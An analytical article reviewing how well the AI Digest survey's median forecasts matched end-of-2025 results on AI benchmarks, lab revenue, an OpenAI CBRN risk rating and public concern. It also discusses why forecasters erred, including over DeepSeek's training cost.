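The AI Digest survey can now be scored. In a review written with the survey's organizers, Epoch AI compared the median answers with what had happened by the end of 2025:

| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (an expert's reference solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
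| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The respondents' forecasts were close to the actual results on most of the benchmarks. The group was unusual, since half of them expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. But those who expected this later scored about as well as those who expected it sooner, so the results don't favour either view of when AGI will arrive.

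The large error was in revenue, which was almost twice the forecast. This was partly because the survey's starting figure included a number for OpenAI that was several months old. Epoch AI estimates that the total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also assumed revenue would grow two to three times a year, which gives at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting point, but it grew about 4.8-fold. On Cybench, some respondents didn't extrapolate the existing trend, and many thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test.

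None of these explanations involves DeepSeek. The survey closed before anyone could have concluded from R1 that its low price would ruin the American companies' business. That belief would have led people to forecast too little revenue, as the respondents did.

The survey also asked about risks and public opinion. OpenAI rates how much its models could help someone create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that this rating would rise from medium to high by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI counts it as having risen. Respondents had not expected models to give non-experts meaningful help. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

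V3's training cost bears on all these questions only indirectly. A forecaster who had wrongly treated V3 as a huge break from the trend might have scored better on revenue and cybersecurity than one who updated carefully, because the median forecasts for both were too low. The errors that forecasters have explained themselves had other causes. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a forecaster at METR, describes predictions about software engineering that looked much too low after about a month. If time horizons had kept growing at their 2019 to 2025 rate, the best models would have reached somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. *AI 2027* made the opposite error. Its mid-2026 review estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the speed in the scenario.

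In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project mistakenly wrote that the real cost of training had probably been closer to $1.6 billion than to the reported $6 million. The $6 million figure was roughly accurate for one training run, while $1.6 billion is a disputed estimate of what all of DeepSeek's servers cost. The project used the higher figure to argue that DeepSeek had succeeded by buying many chips before the restrictions took effect, and that such successes would become harder. The mistake probably had little effect on its forecast of China's lag, which depended mainly on each country's share of the world's chips.
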